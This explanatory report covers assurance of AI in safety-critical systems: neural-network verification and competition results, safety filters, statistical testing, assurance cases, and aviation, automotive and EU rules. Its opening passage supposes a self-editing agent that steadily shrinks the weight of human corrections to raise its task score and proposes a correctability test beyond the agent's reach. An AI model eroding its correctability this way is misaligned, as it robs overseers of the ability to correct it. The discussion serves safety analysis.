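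Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections. Each time it edits itself, it halves the weight it gives to corrections, because this slightly improves its task score. After ten edits, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect. The agent may still behave well in familiar tests, so that nobody notices the problem until they need to change its behaviour.

The logic is sound, but the supporting experiment is limited. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to a fixed limit and then well beyond it. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.5%. The improvement from a standard set of corrections fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points, but each figure had a reported spread of more than 0.3 points. The classifier did not modify itself, and Wang and colleagues call the study a toy.

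One proposal is to test correctability directly. After each proposed edit to the agent, the developers would give the new version a fixed set of corrections and measure how much its behaviour changes in related cases. They would reject the edit if the behaviour changed too little, however good the agent's other results were. The agent must not have access to the mechanism that makes this decision, or it could edit that too.

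Control theory has two other ways to deal with agents that change themselves. Eslami and Yu include the agent's changes in the system they analyse, so their guarantee covers any sequence of changes within the budget for changes. The other way is to use a safety filter outside the agent's control. The filter's proof still holds when the agent changes itself, just as it does when a planner is retrained. For example, if the filter limits the agent's payments to $50, the limit holds however the agent rewrites itself, provided every payment passes through the filter. The proof no longer applies if the agent can open a second account and make payments that bypass the filter.

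## How does control-theoretic assurance compare with verifying the learned component?

A safety filter's proof holds for any agent because it doesn't depend on the agent's network. The opposite strategy is to prove properties of the network itself. A trained network is a fixed function, so a computer can analyze a whole range of inputs at once instead of testing them one by one.

### Proving a property of a network

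A property consists of a region of inputs and a set of permitted outputs, and the network has the property if every input in the region leads to a permitted output. For an image classifier, the region often contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount at each pixel, and the permitted outputs are those that give the correct label the highest score. This property is called local robustness. It resembles robustness in data control, except that the only circumstances it considers are tiny pixel changes and it includes a reference, the correct label.

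Suppose a tiny network receives a braking request x and should turn it into a command that the brakes can carry out, between 0 and 6 metres per second squared. It has two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6).

The property is that y lies between 0 and 6 for every x from −4 to 12. Testing x = −4, 3 and 12 gives 0, 3 and 6, which are all permitted, but infinitely many other requests remain untested.

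Bound propagation passes the whole range through the network. In its simplest form, it treats each neuron separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 12 and ReLU(x − 6) between 0 and 6, so y must lie between −6 and 12. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the largest value of one neuron with the smallest value of the other, and no single x produces both.

Enclosing each neuron between two straight lines keeps the link to x. Over this range, ReLU(x) is never above 0.75(x + 4), and ReLU(x − 6) is never below 0.75(x − 6). Therefore

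y ≤ 0.75(x + 4) − 0.75(x − 6) = 7.5.

A similar pair of lines gives y ≥ −1.5. The bounds are much tighter but still too loose to prove the property, so the tool splits the problem at x = 6, where ReLU(x − 6) switches on. Below 6, that neuron outputs zero and the other one outputs between 0 and 6. Above 6, y = x − (x − 6) = 6. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Every neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, the tool uses the bounds to settle most branches long before it has split every neuron. A run can end in a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

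### What the tools can do

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that 13 tools competed in the main track on 24 benchmarks, which contained 3,373 properties of 467 networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks the year before. The 2026 networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, which also produced several of the closed-loop proofs described earlier, settled 94% of the properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

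| Benchmark | Input region | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier, 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified object detector | Small changes to images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 of 72 |
| Vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | Changes of up to 1/255 per pixel | 123 of 200 |
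| Classifiers trained to be easier to verify | Changes of up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 per pixel | 38 of 60 |
| Indoor object recognition, up to 7.4 million parameters | Camera movements of about 0.01 millimetres, or tiny rotations | 99 of 100 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its size, the kinds of operation it uses and the size of the input region. The largest image classifier has over 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the classifier's properties.

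The 94% figure also depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the properties came from one benchmark with networks of about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. It settled 91% of the rest. Neither figure is the chance that a tool will succeed on the network in a particular car.

Training a network to be verifiable lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition labels 57% of a standard set of small photographs correctly, and tools can prove 35% robust to changes of up to 8/255. With a limit of 2/255, a network of the same design labels 84% correctly, and tools can prove 66% robust.

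Verification tools can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool produced 955 of these cases because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. But NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, produced 94, and α,β-CROWN produced one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

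A false proof is usually discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN settled. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs an independent check. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that another program can check.

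Rounding causes a subtler problem. For a cruise-control network with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property must have both a proof and a counterexample. No tool lost points, probably because the rules allow a counterexample that violates the property only within a rounding tolerance of 0.0001. In such a case, the exact mathematical function may satisfy the property while the code in the car, which rounds its numbers, violates it.

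### Guaranteed safe AI

A car company cares less about its network's outputs than about what they do on the road. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending verification to those effects, for AI systems in general. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
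- a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification, as far as the world model is correct.

For the braking car, the world model would describe the brakes, the road, other traffic and how the camera turns a scene into an image. The specification might allow one collision in 10 million kilometres, and the guarantee can be a bound on a probability. The world model can combine several competing descriptions, and it must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where an exact description is impossible, it should overestimate the dangers.

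This structure is familiar from control engineering, where a safety filter also has a model of the plant, a set of acceptable states and a certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues extend its scope to specifications as broad as "never take an action that may plausibly harm a human". They compare current AI testing to bridge-building before engineers understood structures well. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

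Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded a programme to build such tools since 2024, at first under Dalrymple. In late 2025 it cancelled planned work on specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme had moved £18 million from machine learning to proof tools. She wrote that it had also stopped pinning its hopes on an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified gatekeeper, because she considers a timely agreement less likely.

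The first applications of ARIA's programme are in cybersecurity, possibly including a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. Software suits this approach because its specification can be exact and the processor it runs on behaves predictably. An earlier American programme, HACMS, showed that verified components could withstand sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Power grids, medical devices and other physical systems are later targets, so the programme does not yet provide evidence that a world model can support a guarantee for a car in traffic.

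A common objection is that a world model only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues this in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says he would rather see the time spent on analysing specific threats. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, lists the talk as one of the two most substantive critiques.

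Replacing a problem with an easier one can still be progress, for example if engineers only need to measure the brakes to apply a proof about stopping. But if the proof assumes that a certain formula describes how every obstacle looks to the camera, checking that assumption is at least as hard as checking the network.

Overestimating a danger helps only when it has a known limit. An engineer can assume very weak brakes and accept a lower speed. But for a system that gives medical advice, a cautious model would have to include every way a patient might misunderstand or misuse an answer, and few useful answers could then be proved harmless.

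### When proofs are cheap

AI systems now produce long proofs that a computer can check line by line. They also write verification tools. Researchers created Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 properties in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers.

If a small, reliable program checks each step of a proof, nobody needs to trust the AI that found it. When proofs are easy to produce, networks are also easier to update, since an AI could redo the proof after each retraining. But several difficulties remain.

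A property may be false. If the camera network misses a grey mattress at 45 metres, no prover can show that it reports every obstacle within 48 metres. A better search finds the counterexample sooner, but the developers still have to fix the network. Even a true property may have no short proof, as with the Lyapunov certificates that are co-NP-complete to check.

Writing the specification can be harder than finding the proof. Engineers who wanted to state "the network reports every obstacle" as a mathematical claim about images would need a formula that determines which images contain obstacles, and they could use that formula in place of the network. They might instead prove something easier, such as "whenever the network reports an obstacle within 48 metres, the car brakes". A proof checker would accept this proof even for a network that never reports anything, because such a network trivially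 satisfies the property.

Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs grow, and part of her programme aims to help people examine these. She also points out that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question. For example, a valid proof about a car's camera network does not cover a new network that the car downloads later.

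### How much testing can establish

A proof cannot establish how well the brakes grip or how often the camera network misses an obstacle, so engineers have to measure these. Suppose they want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the network reports fewer than one obstacle in a million too late. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the claim to stand, a network that fails once in a million trials must have at most a 5% chance of passing:

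(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999999) ≈ 3 million.

If one failure occurs, the number rises to about 4.7 million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without intervention probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. The test supports that conclusion with only 63% confidence, because a car that fails an average of once per million miles has a 37% chance of passing.

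If the car meets a stationary obstacle once every 1,000 kilometres, 3 million encounters take 3 billion kilometres. A thousand cars each driving 100,000 kilometres a year would need 30 years. Staged encounters are quicker, but they support the claim only if they represent the obstacles, weather and light that drivers meet. Individual images do not count as independent trials, because a network that fails on one picture of an obstacle will tend to fail on others taken in the same second. The result also applies to only one version of the network, so the count starts again after retraining unless the engineers can justify carrying over the old results.

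Aviation has a much stricter target than one in a million. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the acceptable rate for catastrophic aircraft failures at about one in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing on a single system would take about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers instead examine the design until they have strong reasons to believe it contains no faults, and use tests to support that belief.

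The prior examination lets the same amount of testing support a longer prediction. If a system has run for n hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has only about an even chance of running for another n. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that with 95% prior confidence that the design is free of faults, the same test supports a prediction for about 10n hours. A manufacturer could then test for 10,000 hours, operate a small fleet for its first 100,000 hours, and use that experience to justify the next period.

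They do not believe anyone can examine a neural network in this way, because training produces it by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. Network verification is a partial answer. A proof can rule out some faults completely, but it covers only the properties someone managed to specify.

### Guarding the AI instead of trusting it

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assuring the system around the AI. In what they call the dependability perspective, the AI may be unreliable as long as simpler, conventionally engineered guards catch its failures. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers try to assure the AI itself through careful training, internal guardrails and automated examination. They see merit in both but consider guaranteed safe AI speculative.

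Control-theoretic assurance works best when the guard that overrides the learned component has its own source of information. A drone that must stay inside a virtual fence can carry a guard that reads the drone's position from an ordinary navigation system and turns it back with an ordinary autopilot. The guarantee then holds whatever the AI does. Engineers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it doesn't need AI to recognise other traffic.

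The guard of a car on a public road needs to know how far away obstacles are. If it gets those distances from the same camera network as the planner, it inherits that network's errors. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that safety checks against a faulty picture of the surroundings do no good. The earlier filter that received a distance 5 metres too long is an example.

One option is a cruder guard with separate sensors, such as an emergency brake that uses radar and no machine learning. It would protect against only some dangers, because a forward collision is only one kind of accident. An American study of accidents involving human drivers used 37 categories. An emergency brake also tends to act late and abruptly, and the planner has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set it off.

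A crude guard can still have an advantage. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never worked out her path. A guard that tracked any solid object, whatever its type, might have followed her from the start. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 112 metres in 5.6 seconds, more than three times the distance it needs to stop.

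The guard could also use a second learned perception system with a different design and training data. If each system misses one obstacle in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. But fog and unusual objects are hard for every camera. If the second system misses a tenth of the obstacles the first one misses, the joint rate is one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. Confirming a rate of one in 100 million by testing would take about 300 million trials. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different systems together are usually more reliable than one, but they see no feasible way to demonstrate that the failures are independent.

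### The approaches side by side

| | Verify the network | Prove the closed loop | Filter the actions | Test the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Every input in a region gives a permitted output | The modelled loop converges or avoids failure | The plant stays in the safe set, whatever the controller proposes | The failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence |
| Main assumption | The region contains the inputs that matter | The equations and error bounds are correct | The error bounds are correct and the fallback works | Future conditions resemble the tests |
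| What engineers must model | The network | The network, the plant and its sensors | The plant and its sensors | The conditions of use |
| What limits scale | Undecided neurons and large input regions | State variables, duration and network size | State variables, but not the controller's size | The rarity of the failure |
| Typical way to fail | A real input lies outside the region | The plant departs from its equations | The state estimate omits an obstacle | Conditions change |
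| After an update | Repeat the proof | Repeat the proof | Keep the proof if only the controller changed | Repeat the tests or justify keeping the old results |

Guaranteed safe AI would extend closed-loop proofs by replacing the plant's equations with a world model. Data control is not in the table because it defines properties but has no method of proving them.

Verification and filtering both work well for the braking car's planner. Suppose the planner is a small network that receives only a distance and a speed. A verifier could prove that the network brakes fully whenever the margin is too small. Verification would reveal a fault before the car is sold, but the engineers would have to repeat the proof after every update. A filter's proof still holds after the planner is retrained, but the filter may brake abruptly to correct a fault that verification would have found in advance. Because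 the network has only two inputs, the engineers can use both methods.

The camera network is much harder to verify. A tool might prove that, for a photograph of an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the network still detects the obstacle if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range. But when the car moves half a metre forward, a pixel at the end of a nearby lane marking may change from white to grey, by 100/255 or more, so the proof doesn't cover the new view.

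Engineers could define the region by the camera's position instead of by pixel values, as the indoor benchmark in the table does. But the camera movements in that benchmark are tiny. With regions that extend 0.01 millimetres either way, covering distances from 48 to 100 metres would take 2.6 million proofs for one obstacle on one road in one kind of light.

Another benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 comes closer to the problem. One network generates images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another estimates the distance from the image. Each property requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12, so the estimator failed the accuracy requirement in most cases. The images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and four numbers determine everything in them except the distance. As with the runway images described earlier, the proofs cover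 only images the generator can produce.

The filter needs a bound on the error in the estimated distance. Verification cannot yet supply that bound for real roads, and control theory has no other way to derive it. Both approaches therefore depend on a description of how scenes become images, which is still missing. The filter's advantage is that its requirement for perception is an exact limit in metres, so testers know what to measure.

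### A verified guard around an unverified network

A large network can remain unverified if a small, verified component can override it. One benchmark in the competition contains 12 networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, each combining a learned safety certificate with a controller and the equations of a simple plant. Three tools proved six of the 12 properties and refuted the other six. A proved certificate shows that the controller keeps the plant inside a defined set of safe states, and a Simplex filter can use that controller as its fallback. Ammann plans to certify similar combinations of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup.

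The same idea is harder to apply to language. In another benchmark, a language model turns each message to a chatbot into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. A separate classifier with 128 hidden neurons uses these numbers to screen the message, for instance to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The researchers generated many rephrasings of a message and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The property to be verified is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

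The two leading tools settled all 1,080 properties, but only 418 were true, so the classifier failed 61% of its requirements. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence. Even if all the properties had been true, the language model that produces the 30 numbers would still be unverified. A new rephrasing can also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A small verified guard for text has the same weakness as a car's filter, because both depend on a large learned system to describe the situation.

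Monitoring can reveal when such a dependence has become dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking minor safety claims during operation, such as that a car keeps at least one metre from pedestrians, because violations can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The braking car could record how far away each stationary obstacle was when the camera network first reported it. A first report at 40 metres may be harmless if the car is moving slowly, but it shows that the network does not meet its 48-metre requirement. The record would omit any obstacle the network never reported, so the car would need a second sensor, such as radar, to find those.

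## What do standards and regulators accept as evidence?

The maker of the braking car may have a proof about its filter, test results for its camera network and a log of first reports from the road. A regulator still needs to know how these fit together. Engineers explain this in an assurance case, also called a safety case. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of such a case as claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can confirm each directly.

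### An assurance case for the braking car

Suppose the main claim is that the car hits a stationary obstacle in its lane at most once in 10 million kilometres while driving at up to 20 metres per second on dry, level roads in daylight. This is equivalent to the earlier allowance of one failure in 10,000 approaches. The car has the safety filter described earlier, which accounts for distance estimates up to 5 metres too long.

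The filter's proof shows that the car will stop in time, whatever the planner does, if certain assumptions hold. In the assurance case, the proof is the argument that connects those assumptions to the main claim. Each assumption then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence:

| Assumption | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the car by 6 m/s² within 0.2 s of the command | Brake tests, inspection records | Worn pads, a heavy trailer |
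| The network reports every obstacle from 48 m and never overestimates its distance by more than 5 m | 30,000 representative approaches without a failure | An obstacle type missing from the tests, a new camera, retraining |
| Every brake command passes through the filter, which always runs on time | Software verification, timing tests | A second path to the brakes, an overloaded processor |
| The car stays within its conditions of use | A speed limiter, rain and light sensors | Rain that the sensors detect too late |

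Retraining the camera network invalidates the second of these claims, but retraining the planner invalidates none of them. The evidence for the network also uses the whole allowance of one failure in 10,000 approaches, leaving none for worn brakes or sudden rain. If the network may use only half of that, testers need about 60,000 approaches without a failure.

Evidence from the road can invalidate a claim after the car is on sale. Locherer and colleagues recommend using safety performance indicators to check whether a claim still holds. In their example, a detector that misses a person in five successive images triggers an investigation. The braking car's maker could instead count the network's late first reports. If the network is late once in 10,000 approaches, as claimed, 50,000 approaches should produce about five late reports. At that rate, twelve or more would occur only about 0.5%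 of the time, so seeing that many would be a good reason to reopen the case.

### The rules in December 2026

Standards are not laws. But product laws typically require manufacturers to follow the state of the art, which can include standards, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) note in *What’s Really Different with AI?*. The main rules differ in what they examine and in how much credit they give a runtime safeguard, such as a safety filter:

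| Rule | Status | Evidence about | Can a safeguard reduce what the learned component must show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | The system, and how developers built its hardware and software | Yes, if it is sufficiently independent |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Both | Yes, if it lowers the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Mainly the component | Partly |
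| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Both | Yes, if the safety case justifies it |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Both | Partly |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Mainly the component | Only through the system-level assessment |
| ASTM F3269 | Revised 2021 | The system around the component | Yes, this is its purpose |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with high-risk duties phased in later | Both | It can support robustness, but the other duties remain |

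ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers may divide a level-D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. For example, a guard can be built to level D while the planner needs only ordinary quality management. If both rely on the same camera network, they are not independent enough to divide the requirement this way.

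ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, which can come from a sensor's limits, an incomplete specification or foreseeable misuse. For example, a neural network that processes a car's camera images may miss a grey mattress while working as its developers built it. Engineers look for the "triggering conditions" that expose a weakness, then improve the system or restrict its use, such as by lowering the car's top speed in rain.

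ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for the data, training, testing and monitoring of AI in vehicles. A month earlier, Ullrich and colleagues had judged that car standards lagged behind general AI standards in their treatment of data and the whole life cycle, both of which ISO/PAS 8800 covers. It focuses on models trained before use and says that models which keep learning on the road may face other requirements.

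UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous products that requires a safety case but does not prescribe a particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore rely on a filter, provided it justifies the filter's assumptions. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires an assurance argument, so a control-theoretic proof can form part of the argument under either standard.

Test results can also be misleading. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), warns that manufacturers may tune their cars to a fixed list of test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios, and test each driving function as well as the car's overall behaviour. It also recommends that manufacturers report incidents together with the distance driven, since ten collisions in 10,000 kilometres is a rate 1,000 times higher than ten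 in 10 million.

### Risks that have nothing to do with AI

Nolte and colleagues argue that engineers should distinguish the risks of driving in an unpredictable world from those of using AI. In their example, a car approaches parked vehicles that hide a pedestrian who is about to step out. If the specification ignores hidden pedestrians, the car may drive too fast to stop, whether it uses AI or is controlled entirely by hand-written rules.

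An example shows why the distinction is useful. Suppose a pedestrian could step out 10 metres ahead of the braking car. The car needs 16 metres to stop from 50 km/h, so it would hit the pedestrian even if its detector were perfect and had no delay. The highest safe speed would be 39 km/h with no delay, and about 28 km/h if detection and the start of braking take 0.6 seconds. The speed limit comes from an analysis of the whole system, and only the 0.6 seconds depends on the network and the equipment around it. A company that treated the whole problem as an AI problem might spend years improving the detector when it needed to reduce the car's speed.

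The two analyses can be conceptually separate without being carried out in isolation. Nolte and colleagues argue that researchers and standards already separate "AI" from "non-AI" problems too sharply. They recommend first analysing the car's behaviour without assuming any particular technology, then deriving requirements for each component. In their example, the system-level analysis produces a requirement that the training data include labelled hidden areas.

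The last step, turning the results of a system-level analysis into requirements for a model, is still weak. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on such an analysis already existing but provides no specific method for this step. For example, the requirement "The data must contain labelled hidden areas" does not specify how many areas are needed or how accurately the network must recognise them. Nolte and colleagues acknowledge that their case study is hypothetical and that the method needs further research.

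### Aviation's limits on learned components

Conventional standards for aircraft software call for developers to trace code to requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that test coverage provides little evidence about a neural network. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

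EASA's learning assurance requires developers to show that the data represent the conditions of use, that the trained model performs well on independent data, and that it still does so on the aircraft's own computer. They must also bound how much worse the model could perform on new data and allow for this in the system's safety assessment.

The choice of bound matters a great deal. Suppose the camera network makes no errors in 30,000 independent test approaches. A general statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits its true error rate with 95% confidence to

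√(ln 20 / (2 × 30,000)) ≈ 0.7%.

This is 70 times the allowed rate of one in 10,000. A calculation that accounts for the absence of errors gives 0.01%, which meets the target. EASA accepts that a bound may require impractically large margins, in which case the developer needs a stronger bound or a different system design.

EASA also points out that such error rates are averages. If one obstacle in 20,000 is a grey mattress, a network that misses every grey mattress can still have an average error rate below one in 10,000. Developers therefore have to look for conditions in which errors cluster.

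Aviation grades software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) through B and C to D (minor). EASA's 2024 guidance initially excludes learned components at levels A and B. It also excludes reinforcement learning and models that keep learning in use. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Its comment period ended on 12 August.

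EASA is also preparing formal rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported plans for a second in 2026. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 as proposals. In the meantime, the agency can set special conditions for individual projects.

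The joint standard from two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is also unfinished. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft limited to supervised models trained before use, up to level C. For some air traffic software, the draft would allow one level higher than EASA's 2024 guidance. The committee had about 1,800 comments to address after its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. The page for the committee, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

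Regulators also disagree about what the standard should emphasise. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants evidence of the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity, and of whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA uses "sensitivity" to mean how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, which is closer to what "robustness" means in data control than to what "sensitivity" means there.

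Aviation has the same gap that Nolte and colleagues found in car standards. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA provides little guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into learning assurance requirements.

### When a safeguard earns credit

EASA accepts that developers may be unable to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability, and lets them make up for some of the gaps by monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup when necessary. Developers cannot use this safeguard to make up for gaps in the safety assessment or in information security. EASA may also require the safeguard to be independent of the learned component.

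Safeguards are attractive partly because network verification remains limited. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for collision-avoidance networks, in which no tool was both complete and scalable. However, the best tool in VNN-COMP 2026 settled every listed property of the ACAS Xu networks.

An independent safeguard can also lower the level that a learned component needs. Under ARP4754B, the general standard for developing aircraft systems, if two sufficiently independent functions protect against a catastrophic failure, one may need level A and the other only level C. In principle, a learned controller paired with a conventional safeguard at level A could therefore need only level C, the highest that EASA currently accepts for learned components. The safeguard has to be outside the learned component, because EASA does not allow reduced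 levels for the parts within it.

ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex function with a filter, in an arrangement much like the Simplex architecture. The main assurance effort goes into the filter. An applicant who follows the standard has evidence to offer, but the aviation authority decides whether it is enough for a particular aircraft.

None of this helps much if the guard relies on a neural network for perception, because the network is then part of the guard and must meet the same level of assurance. If that level is A, EASA's current guidance excludes the network.

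### A neural network that satisfied the FAA

The FAA has agreed on how to certify one neural network, which Collins Aerospace developed to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins gave the FAA three main kinds of evidence:

- a description of the network, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate;
- an account of where the training data came from and how Collins trained the network;
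- test results showing that the network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA recorded the agreed method in an approved issue paper, a document that settles a new certification question for a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the network had to meet all the normal requirements for its level.

That level was D, the least demanding of the four, because the network only advises and the pilot, who makes the decision, limits the harm a bad recommendation can do. Collins could also use the original algorithm to get a reference answer for any valid input, an advantage that makers of camera networks lack. The case shows that the FAA will accept data and test results for a low-risk network, but not how much evidence a learned controller at level B would need.

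### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets general duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires developers to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, including, where appropriate, the ability to override or stop the system. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. A safety filter could therefore serve as evidence of compliance with Articles 9 and 15, but it would not satisfy the Act's requirements for human oversight or data.

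Human oversight may not prevent an accident when events move quickly. If the braking car's network reports an obstacle at 48 metres, a driver who takes a second to react cannot stop in time, because she needs 53 metres. Oversight of this car has to happen earlier, for instance by switching the function off in bad weather. EASA similarly warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

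The EU's AI Act applies to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through their own safety laws, which have to take its high-risk requirements into account. EASA's NPA 2025-07 is meant to do this for aviation. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its requirements directly to some other products. Locherer and colleagues describe the process for a learned safety component in a factory machine. An outside assessor examines the product or the manufacturer's quality system under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Under the AI Act, the assessor may also need access to the training data and the model, and may ask for more tests or retraining. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of qualified assessors.

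Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU has since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, under amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

Article 15 also contains the clause on feedback loops, which applies to systems that keep learning after release. Developers must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence such a system's later inputs. This may not cover the planner that causes more cut-ins by predicting them. If its maker freezes each version before release and retrains it in the laboratory, the system might not count as one that keeps learning after release. Its predictions also come true, so they are hard to call biased.

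A separate data governance clause, which EASA quotes in its presentation on NPA 2025-07, is broader in one respect. It requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This could apply to retraining on fleet data, even if each released version is frozen. But neither clause requires developers to measure or limit the loop's gain, so a manufacturer could examine its data carefully and still not know how many of the cut-ins its own planner caused.
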